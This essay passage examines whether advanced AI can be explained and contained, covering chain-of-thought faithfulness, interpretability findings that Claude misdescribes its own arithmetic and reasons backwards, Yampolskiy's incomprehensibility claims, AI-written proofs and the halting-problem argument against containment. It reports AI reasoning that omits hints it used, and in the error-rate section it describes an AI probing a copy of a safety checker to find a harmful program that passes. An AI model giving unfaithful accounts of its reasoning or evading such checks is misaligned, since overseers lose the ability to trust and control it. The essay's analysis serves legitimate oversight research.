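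They take the increase as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, and argue that luck would have produced similar growth for every type of hint. But luck could also produce different growth for different hints. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 90%. If the chance for the answer key were only 0.1% per attempt, the total would be under 2%. An applicant also usually gets only one letter from the bank, rather than 16 attempts at an explanation.

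Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge another weakness in their experiments. The model they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated two of their tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their findings didn't change.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a trained model performs internally, rather than relying on what it writes about itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports one of the clearest results, a description of how Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59.

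Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses two routes at once. One roughly estimates the total, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the total somewhere from 88 to 97, for example, and the last digit has to be 5, the answer must be 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

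Claude's account of its own arithmetic was wrong, but the researchers' account is simple and, as far as they can tell, accurate. So somebody else may be able to explain an agent that can't explain itself. This matters for another of Yampolskiy's arguments, that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence, because he supports it with cases of people failing to explain themselves. They can't explain how they recognise faces, and in experiments, patients with divided brains made up reasons for what they had done.

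Tracing can also reveal when a model has worked backwards. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a case in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should end with and then found steps that led there. Someone who read only the steps would have thought they produced the number. Similarly, when Claude writes poetry, it chooses a rhyming word first and then composes a line that ends with it.

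Zaman and Srivastava looked inside models for hints that the written reasoning had left out. They used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate results into the words they most resemble. Words related to the professor's hint appeared inside the models even when the written reasoning never mentioned it, often near the word "answer", after phrases such as "on the other hand", or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that information about the hint was present, but not that it affected the answer, so the researchers also needed the experiment with the hint removed.

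These methods still explain only a small part of what a model does. Anthropic's researchers say they don't understand how models do most things. Even for short, simple prompts, their method captured only a fraction of the computation, and some of what they saw may have come from their tools rather than the model. They needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

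Those are limits of 2025 methods, and better tools or automation could reduce them. But success in explaining arithmetic is weak evidence that harder tasks can be explained, because people already know several simple ways to add two numbers and can recognise them. Nobody knows how much of the remaining computation has an explanation as short as the one for 36 plus 59.

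## Incomprehensibility, or explanations that people could not follow

Even if an AI gives a fully accurate explanation, however long or difficult, Yampolskiy claims that for certain decisions no human could completely understand it. He calls this incomprehensibility.

The words "completely" and "no human" greatly affect what the claim covers. One expert who understood the whole explanation would refute it for that decision, but a team of experts who each understood a different part would not. By this standard, a modern airliner may already be incomprehensible, since probably nobody knows everything about its engines, its software and the chemistry of its paint.

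Brcic and Yampolskiy later listed incomprehensibility as unproven. They pointed out that the original argument treats an explanation as a proof and defines understanding only vaguely, as checking that proof.

### Gödel and unprovable truths

For Yampolskiy, an ideal explanation is a proof that a decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. He compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs. Some true statements have no proof, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

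The mathematical result behind this is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931. It applies to any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For every such system, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

A stronger system may be able to prove a statement that a weaker one cannot. For example, Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero, though they can grow enormously first. Mathematicians cannot prove this from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but they can using axioms about infinite sets.

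The bigger problem is that Gödel's theorem limits what people can prove about whether a decision was right, not what they can find out about its cause. If the warehouse AI turns off a heater, there is a finite record of its sensor readings and calculations. That record would show what led to the decision, even if nobody could ever prove that it was the best one. And the AI can't have relied on a proof that doesn't exist. If it guessed, people could explain the decision accurately by saying that it guessed and what it based the guess on.

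Yampolskiy acknowledges that pairing decisions with mathematical statements doesn't preserve what the decisions are about, so the choice of statements is arbitrary. Someone could instead pair the decisions with provable statements (1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on) and conclude that every decision has an explanation.

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the chess example. The rules of chess can limit how long a game lasts, so there are finitely many possible games. Any true claim about who can force a win can therefore be proved by going through them, though there may be too many for a person to read.

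### Proofs too long to read

Philosophers call a proof unsurveyable if it is too long or complicated for a person to read through and check. In a forced checkmate in 12 moves, the opponent makes 11 replies. If she has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of 23 moves. If she has three, it has 3^11, or 177,147, lines. Someone who checked one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about a year to check them all.

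In a similar example, Yampolskiy says that anyone could in principle rewrite a neural network as a tree of "if" statements, but that this would make it "human-readable not human-understandable". If the bank's loan network used a hundred yes/no features, a complete tree could have about 10^30 branches.

Some solid mathematics supports this argument. There is no formula for the longest proof that a statement of a given length could need. If there were, a computer could work out whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Some provable statements therefore need proofs more than a million times as long as the statements themselves.

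But a very long proof may have a short replacement that nobody has noticed. For example, if two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement, which would produce an enormous record of failed attempts. A person could prove it in a few lines by noticing that opposite corners are the same colour. Removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

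The mathematics also doesn't show that a superintelligence's decisions would depend on statements with no short proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list unsurveyability as unproven. Whether a proof is too long to follow presumably depends on how many people are reading it and how much time they have.

### Minds with more states than ours

According to the pigeonhole principle, if eleven letters go into ten pigeonholes, at least one hole will contain two or more. Yampolskiy applies this to minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so he concludes that people could never fully understand those minds.

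The principle shows that a person can't have a separate mental state for each state of the larger mind, but understanding something rarely requires this. A row of 1,000 light switches has about 10^301 possible settings, and although nobody could picture each one, anyone can understand the row. Even if the row had more settings than a human brain has states, it would be no harder to understand.

People manage this by finding rules that cover many cases at once. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, but an engineer can ignore almost everything about them and still know that halving the air's volume at the same temperature doubles its pressure. Similarly, the rules for carrying digits work for every addition, including those nobody has seen.

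These rules leave out details, so the engineer can't say where any particular molecule is. If an AI's decision depended on every detail of its internal state, as a lottery draw depends on exactly how the balls bounce, a rule about averages wouldn't explain it. But Yampolskiy's definition is about certain decisions rather than whole minds, and the pigeonhole principle doesn't show how much of a mind any one decision depends on.

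### Concepts that need more intelligence

Yampolskiy also argues that some concepts may be too difficult for any human to understand. He notes that prospective students of the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, compared with 148 for prospective history students. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults talk about a seed and an egg instead of DNA. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than that between the adult and the child.

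He predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score compares a person with other people and isn't an amount of intelligence. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, 250 is ten standard deviations above average. If scores followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in 10^23 would reach 250, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Nobody could calibrate a test at that level or find out which concepts required a score that high.

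The comparison with children is better, because people do differ in what they can follow. Still, the same child may understand DNA ten years later. Yampolskiy also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus, but many teenagers now learn it at school. An AI could therefore be much better than people at discovering ideas and still be able to teach those ideas to people.

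In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists things that programs can do and unaided people can't, such as telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. The paper also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that if a surgeon cut the million or so fibres in a baby's optic nerve and reconnected them in a random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

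These are good examples of skills that people can't learn, but people can follow an explanation of a skill without being able to learn it. Anyone who hears LeCun's example can understand why the child would have trouble seeing. People also understand how bats find moths by listening for echoes, even though they can't hunt that way.

The same paper quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested more generally that because dogs can smell odours and hear sounds that people can't, "there could be unthinkable thoughts" as well. But people have learned a lot about sounds they can't hear, because instruments can turn them into graphs and numbers. It is much less clear whether anything could help people learn about a thought they can't think.

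### Weaker and stronger automata

Computer scientists classify simple machines, called automata, by the patterns they can recognise. The weakest kind has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it would have to count how many are still open. If it has only enough states to count to seven, it will fail on a formula that has eight brackets open at once.

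Some machines store information in a stack, a pile of notes from which they can read only the top one. Such a machine can match brackets nested to any depth, but it can't recognise some other patterns, such as a string of letters followed by an exact copy of itself. Yampolskiy suggests that people would likewise be unable to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations.

But a person with a pencil can get around this limit. Someone who can keep only seven open brackets in her head can keep track of more by making a mark for each one. Turing based his 1936 model of a computer on a person calculating on paper. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any computation that a computer can. Strictly speaking, every real computer has finite memory, so even a superintelligence would belong to the weakest class.

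Yampolskiy accepts that people and machines would be in the same class given infinite time, but says that people would fail in practice. This is reasonable, since repeating a chess program's calculations for a single move could take a person decades.

Carrying out the steps of a computation doesn't necessarily lead to understanding it. A clerk who did all of a language model's calculations by hand could produce a sensible reply in Japanese without knowing a word of the language. The philosopher John Searle used a similar example in 1980, about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese. Being able to do the calculations with a pencil means that people aren't a weaker type of automaton, but it doesn't mean that they can understand everything a computer can compute.

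### What Charlesworth proved

Brcic and Yampolskiy do list one incomprehensibility result as proven, although it uses a different definition. The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth asked whether people could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. In his definition, an agent comprehends a system if it can produce correct proofs about it, including proofs about whether programs will stop. The agent can be fallible. His comprehensibility theorem shows that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself in this sense.

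A version of Turing's argument about whether programs stop illustrates the difficulty. In it, an AI tries to prove whether programs will stop, and never proves anything false. A program called Contrary runs the AI on Contrary's own code. Contrary stops if the AI proves that Contrary will run forever, and otherwise keeps running.

The AI can't prove that Contrary will run forever, because then Contrary would stop and the proof would be wrong. It can't prove that Contrary will stop either, because Contrary stops only if the AI proves that it will run forever. Contrary therefore runs forever, and an outsider who knows that the AI never makes a mistake can work this out. But if the AI could prove that it never makes a mistake, it could use the same reasoning to prove that Contrary runs forever, which would make Contrary stop.

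An outsider who knows that the AI is always correct also knows of a question the AI can't answer. This fits the title of Charlesworth's 2006 paper, *Comprehending software correctness implies comprehending an intelligence-related limitation*.

The theorem is weaker support for Yampolskiy's claim than it might seem. It applies to a superintelligence trying to comprehend itself just as much as to a person, so it isn't about a weaker mind failing to follow a stronger one. In the example, the outsider knows something about the AI that the AI can't prove.

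Yampolskiy argues that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. But explaining a single decision takes much less than comprehension in Charlesworth's sense. A woman who can't prove every fact about her own mind can still truthfully say she took an umbrella because rain was forecast.

### Hard to find or hard to follow

Yampolskiy also cites "k-incomprehensibility", a measure of how difficult something is to comprehend. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed it in 1998 to formalize the idea that some good explanations are hard to learn. The higher the *k* of a string of symbols, the more work it takes to get from the string to its best explanation.

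This differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which is high for a list of random digits even though the list has no pattern to understand. It also differs from the time a computer takes to produce the string once it has the right program.

For example, the sequence 3, 3, 5, 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, 4, 3 gives the number of letters in each of the English words "one" to "ten". Many people would need a while to notice this, but anyone who reads English can follow the explanation immediately and work out that the next number is 6.

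So a sequence can have an explanation that is hard to find but easy to follow. A high *k* therefore would not show that people couldn't understand an AI's explanation, since the AI would already have found it. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify k-incomprehensibility as "just definitions" rather than a proven limit.

### McGinn and Deutsch

Philosophers disagree about whether some truths are permanently beyond human understanding. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some may be. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A rat's mind may be closed to something a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to something people can grasp. McGinn thought human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness.

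Cognitive closure is much worse than ignorance, because no teacher could explain a theory to a mind that was closed to it. The 11th-century householder who didn't understand the air conditioner was only ignorant and could have learned how it worked.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being could. He argues from the fact that one general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a form of computation, then an alien or an AI could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to increase their own. On this view, monkeys aren't a guide to human limits, because they lack people's general ability to explain things. Robin Hanson made a similar argument in his reply to Vinge about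 goldfish and abstract thought.

McGinn's view is hard to test because a theory that people can never understand looks exactly like one that nobody has found yet. In 1850, nobody could explain how children inherit their parents' features, which might have seemed like a permanent mystery. McGinn's comparison with animals is also imperfect, since people can at least state the problem of consciousness.

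Deutsch's argument has the same gap as the pencil objection. A person may be able to run any program, but the clerk who calculates a Japanese reply shows that running a program doesn't always mean understanding what it does. The argument also needs the premise that people can turn any explanation into one they understand.

Even if Deutsch is right, he doesn't put a limit on how long it might take a person to understand an explanation. One that took 200 years of study would be comprehensible in his sense, but it would be no use to a warehouse owner who has to decide this afternoon whether to trust her AI.

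### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some researchers have tested whether people can learn an AI's concepts. In a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts inside the self-taught program AlphaZero. They compared the network's internal activity for a good line of play with its activity for a worse one, and looked for patterns that separated the two.

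They then looked for concepts that were missing from human games and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Finally, they chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, even though nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

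This suggests that experts can learn ideas from a superhuman program that did not learn them from people. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The players could also have chosen better moves without completely understanding why AlphaZero would choose them.

The selection of concepts matters even more, because the researchers discarded any that another network couldn't learn. Those they tested were probably easier to teach than most, so we can't infer from the study what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could understand.

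### The four-colour theorem

For about fifty years, mathematicians have had to deal with proofs they can't read in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match.

Appel and Haken's strategy was simple enough to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours. Checking the arrangements took over a thousand hours of computer time.

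The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that because nobody could survey this proof, accepting it changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". Another group later reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still too many to check comfortably by hand. Georges Gonthier then translated the whole argument into a form that a computer could check step by step, and published an account in 2008.

But a proof that people can read may still be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a much shorter proof of the theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

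If complete understanding means following every case, probably no one has completely understood the 1976 proof. But mathematicians understand why its strategy works and know what the computer checked.

### Mathematics written by AI

In 2026, AI models began to produce research mathematics faster than people could read it. One of the first major results came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which was about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

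People understood this result fairly quickly. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing mathematical tools in an area where nobody seemed to have applied them before. The mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that mathematicians had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, they missed the result because they expected the opposite, not because they were unable to understand it.

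A much larger test followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the papers were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". His reaction is evidence that the paper was badly written, but not that the mathematics was beyond him.

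The best-known result in the collection was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and specialists had more success with it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The locations of these zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only requires the real parts to stay below some fixed number less than 1.

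Experts had worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques he and Maksym Radziwiłł developed.

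They also had some help, because people had edited one of the two manuscripts OpenAI released on the problem to make it more readable, as kwnorton notes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. Dunn said he believed this version was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it in late October.

### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found it with Claude. He published no paper explaining it, only code in Lean, a language in which people or AI models can write proofs for a computer to check.

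The code is 17,374,215 lines long. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to finish it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that an independent checking program accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and that Alpöge himself doesn't fully understand some of its methods, which are outside his area of expertise.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof about idealised fluids came first, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids, came second, and Alpöge's result came last.

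The length of the code may exaggerate how difficult the argument is, because formal proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version the de Bruijn factor. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and reports that he thinks much of it may be unnecessary. His original claim that a written version would run to 250,000 pages was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000.

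Other mathematicians expect to shorten the proof a great deal. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that by working together they could reduce it to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000 (WIRED Japan, *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft guide to its methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

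In late November nobody had completely understood the proof, but people had been studying it for only about a week. Failure after so little time is very weak evidence that they can't understand it. The earlier successes are limited evidence too, because the models had learned from human mathematics, and it isn't surprising that their proofs used ideas people already knew. An AI that had developed its own mathematics, as AlphaZero developed its own way of playing chess, might be much harder to follow.

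The Riemann proof also shows why it matters whether understanding a proof requires one person to understand all of it. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Specialists might eventually understand every part of it between them without any one of them understanding the whole.

### What people can learn from an unread proof

Lean checks each step of a proof with a small program called the kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Even so, the kernel's approval is only part of what people need to know. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions about AI-written proofs, which Torres (2026),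 in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

People have to answer the first question by reading and understanding the statement, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community checked that Alpöge's code proved that statement and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

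A proof that everyone can read may be less reliable. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same result without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers, none of which had a Lean proof, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*.

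Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even to people who don't know why. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". If Alpöge's proof is correct, they can drop that condition without reading the proof.

But they can't use its methods to solve other problems until somebody understands them. This is why Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are unimpressed. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. That would exclude Alpöge's code for now. It might also exclude parts of the four-colour proof, which most mathematicians accept, so it may be better to say that a proof can establish a fact without explaining it.

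A readable paper alongside the Lean code doesn't always solve the problem. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations and found that its Lean proof didn't correspond to its written proof. A reader of the paper could therefore see that Lean had accepted the result and wrongly assume that a computer had checked the paper's argument.

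These cases also show a problem with Yampolskiy's idea that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. Suppose the warehouse AI proposes a new heating schedule, with a machine-checked proof that every room will stay between 5°C and 20°C if the equipment works as specified. The owner could rely on this guarantee without reading the proof, but she still wouldn't know why the AI chose that schedule over the thousands of others that would also keep the rooms within that range.

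## Whether computability theory shows that advanced AI cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no computer program can perfectly check every program an AI might run and block the ones that would hurt somebody. If the argument is right, the warehouse owner cannot have a perfect checker for every program her AI might run, even if a computer can check a proof that one heating schedule is safe. The paper concludes that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

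Few people dispute the mathematics, which rests on two well-known results from the theory of computation, but people disagree about what it implies for any AI that might actually be built.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program answers this only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

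Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is a whole number greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that there are none, which would mean the program runs forever. Nobody could be sure of this until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's claim in 1994.

Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem uses the same trick as the program Contrary in the previous section. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a version that starts with a checker that is supposed to determine whether any given program will stop. A programmer builds this checker into a new program, which runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is that the program will stop, it loops forever, and if the answer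 is that it won't, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

Every real checker must therefore fail on some programs, either giving a wrong answer or never answering. It may still answer correctly for many others. For example, a checker can correctly report that a program will stop if that program never repeats an instruction.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether any input leads the program to output the letter X. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

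### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine testers who have perfectly isolated a superintelligence and must decide whether to let it out. The testers would need an algorithm, called Harm, that takes any program and input and works out whether running them would harm people. A second algorithm would then block the harmful programs and allow the rest. The proof that Harm cannot exist runs as follows:

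1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something that harms people.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to harm people. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
4. Harm's answer for the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
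5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

If T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the new program is harmless, but to be sure of that, a checker would have to settle a question that took mathematicians more than 350 years.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider says the proof depends on the need to simulate an AI's behaviour in every possible situation. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution must simulate the program, but none of the proof's five steps uses this claim. The claim isn't true in general either, since a programmer can read a program that prints one sentence and see what it will do without running it.

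A checker could block the program without settling Fermat's claim, on the grounds that the code ends with a harmful step and nobody has shown that the program won't reach it. More generally, a checker could search for up to an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, and block the program if it didn't find one. It would always give an answer, and it would never allow a harmful program if its definition of harm were right and its model of the world were accurate.

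The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker, and implies only that it would block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such a checker by definition, because they call a machine containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. How much this matters depends on which harmless programs the checker blocks. A checker that blocks everything is safe but useless, whereas the owner could accept one that rejects a few odd ways of scheduling the heating.

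### How small an error rate

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves concede that people have made progress on other problems of this kind, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, people would have to deal with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* has the same proof but not this concession. Its abstract calls containment impossible, while the published abstract refers to "total containment".

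A checker's error rate is hard to define because there are infinitely many programs, and the share it gets wrong depends on how one counts them. Englert and colleagues point out that even the way a computer encodes text can greatly change this share.

A low average error rate would also offer little protection against an AI that searched for mistakes. Suppose a checker makes one mistake in a million programs. If the warehouse AI proposes ordinary heating programs, the owner may never see a mistake. But if the AI can test millions of programs against a copy of the checker, it can find a harmful one that the checker allows. The kind of error therefore matters more than the number of errors, because if a checker's only mistakes are blocking safe programs, the AI cannot find a harmful program that the checker allows.

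### From every program to one AI

The theorem is about all programs, whereas a superintelligence would be a single program. To apply the theorem to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, and that the inputs it receives from the world could include any program. They also assume that its programming language has at least one operation that harms people.

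The first assumption matters to the argument. Suppose an AI runs any program it receives and does something harmful once that program finishes. The AI is a single program, but no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether the AI will cause harm.

However, an AI that can run any program creates this problem only if its harmful action depends on the program's outcome. A web browser can run arbitrary programs contained in web pages, but if it isn't connected to the warehouse's boiler, the owner can be sure that no web page will make the boiler overheat the building. Similarly, if a mechanical cut-off turns off the boiler at 20°C, she can know that the boiler won't heat the building beyond that without knowing what the AI is computing.

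Cutting every link between a superintelligence's computations and harm would be much harder, since people would want it to act in the world or at least give them advice. But the assumption that the machine can simulate any program doesn't settle whether those links can be cut.

### The reply from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* on 25 February 2021, after the press had reported the result widely. The response traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem and objects that the argument concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

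CSER is right about this, and a stronger claim is also true. Undecidability never applies to a single case. For one program and one input, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether the first program stops. People may not know which, and Gödel's theorem implies that, for a given set of axioms, some programs run forever but cannot be proved to do so. But this is no reason to expect that an AI designed to be checked would be one of them.

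CSER also responds to the assumption about simulating any program by arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary, and a system that ran programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. People can also carry out any computation with a pencil and enough paper, but they choose their calculations for reasons, and nobody concludes that they are unpredictable in principle.

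In its reply, CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. It does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict in practice.

### Whether a restricted AI would be too weak

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered this kind of objection in their paper. They say that formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, is possible only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They think it could not help with the hardest problems, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, without these.

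The point about languages is weak, because Turing-complete languages can express predictable programs as well as unpredictable ones. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They had written it in C, a Turing-complete language.

None of these problems requires unlimited computation either. A health ministry that wants a vaccine design cannot use one that arrives in a billion years, so it would lose nothing by stopping the program after a year. A program with a fixed time limit does not meet the assumption that it can simulate every program to the end.

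The point about the world is much stronger. The seL4 proof showed that about 8,700 lines of C, written with verification in mind, met a precise specification. Nobody has a precise specification of "does not harm people". Engineers also train modern AI models instead of writing them line by line, and interpretability researchers can explain only a small part of what the models do.

Developers have also moved away from the design CSER suggested. Many AI agents now routinely write and run new programs. Computability theory did not force developers to build them this way, but an argument that developers could build them differently offers little protection if they don't.

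CSER has the better argument about the theorem, but Alfonseca and colleagues have good practical reasons to doubt that today's verification methods would be enough. Those reasons don't depend on the halting problem being undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about undecidability. They add that it isn't obvious whether people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. That is true, but the difference must come from what the superintelligence could do and might want, because the theorem applies equally to phone apps.

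### Decidable in principle

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so whether a program running on one will halt is decidable in principle, but this helps much less than it seems to.

A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, can be in 2³⁰⁰ different states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If it receives no further input and returns to a state it has been in before, it will repeat the same steps forever. After 2³⁰⁰ steps, it must therefore have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, and anyone who had watched it for that long would know whether it ever stops. But a computer that could simulate a billion billion steps a second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to simulate that many.

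*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking any finite computer would take a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. The main difficulty, though, is time rather than size. Checking the 300-bit machine by simulation takes 300 bits for a copy of it, another 300 to count the steps, and a little extra to run the process.

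One can also check a machine without simulating it. Suppose the 300-bit machine starts with the largest number it can store, subtracts one at each step, and stops at zero. No computer could simulate every step, but the machine obviously stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle called the busy beaver to suggest how hard checking might be in practice. It concerns very simple Turing machines that start with a blank tape and eventually stop. Among those with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver leaves the most symbols on the tape. The best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and when Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper, nobody could rule out about 40 other candidates. One six-state machine ran for more than 10^36,534 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with far more states, would be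 harder to check than these machines.

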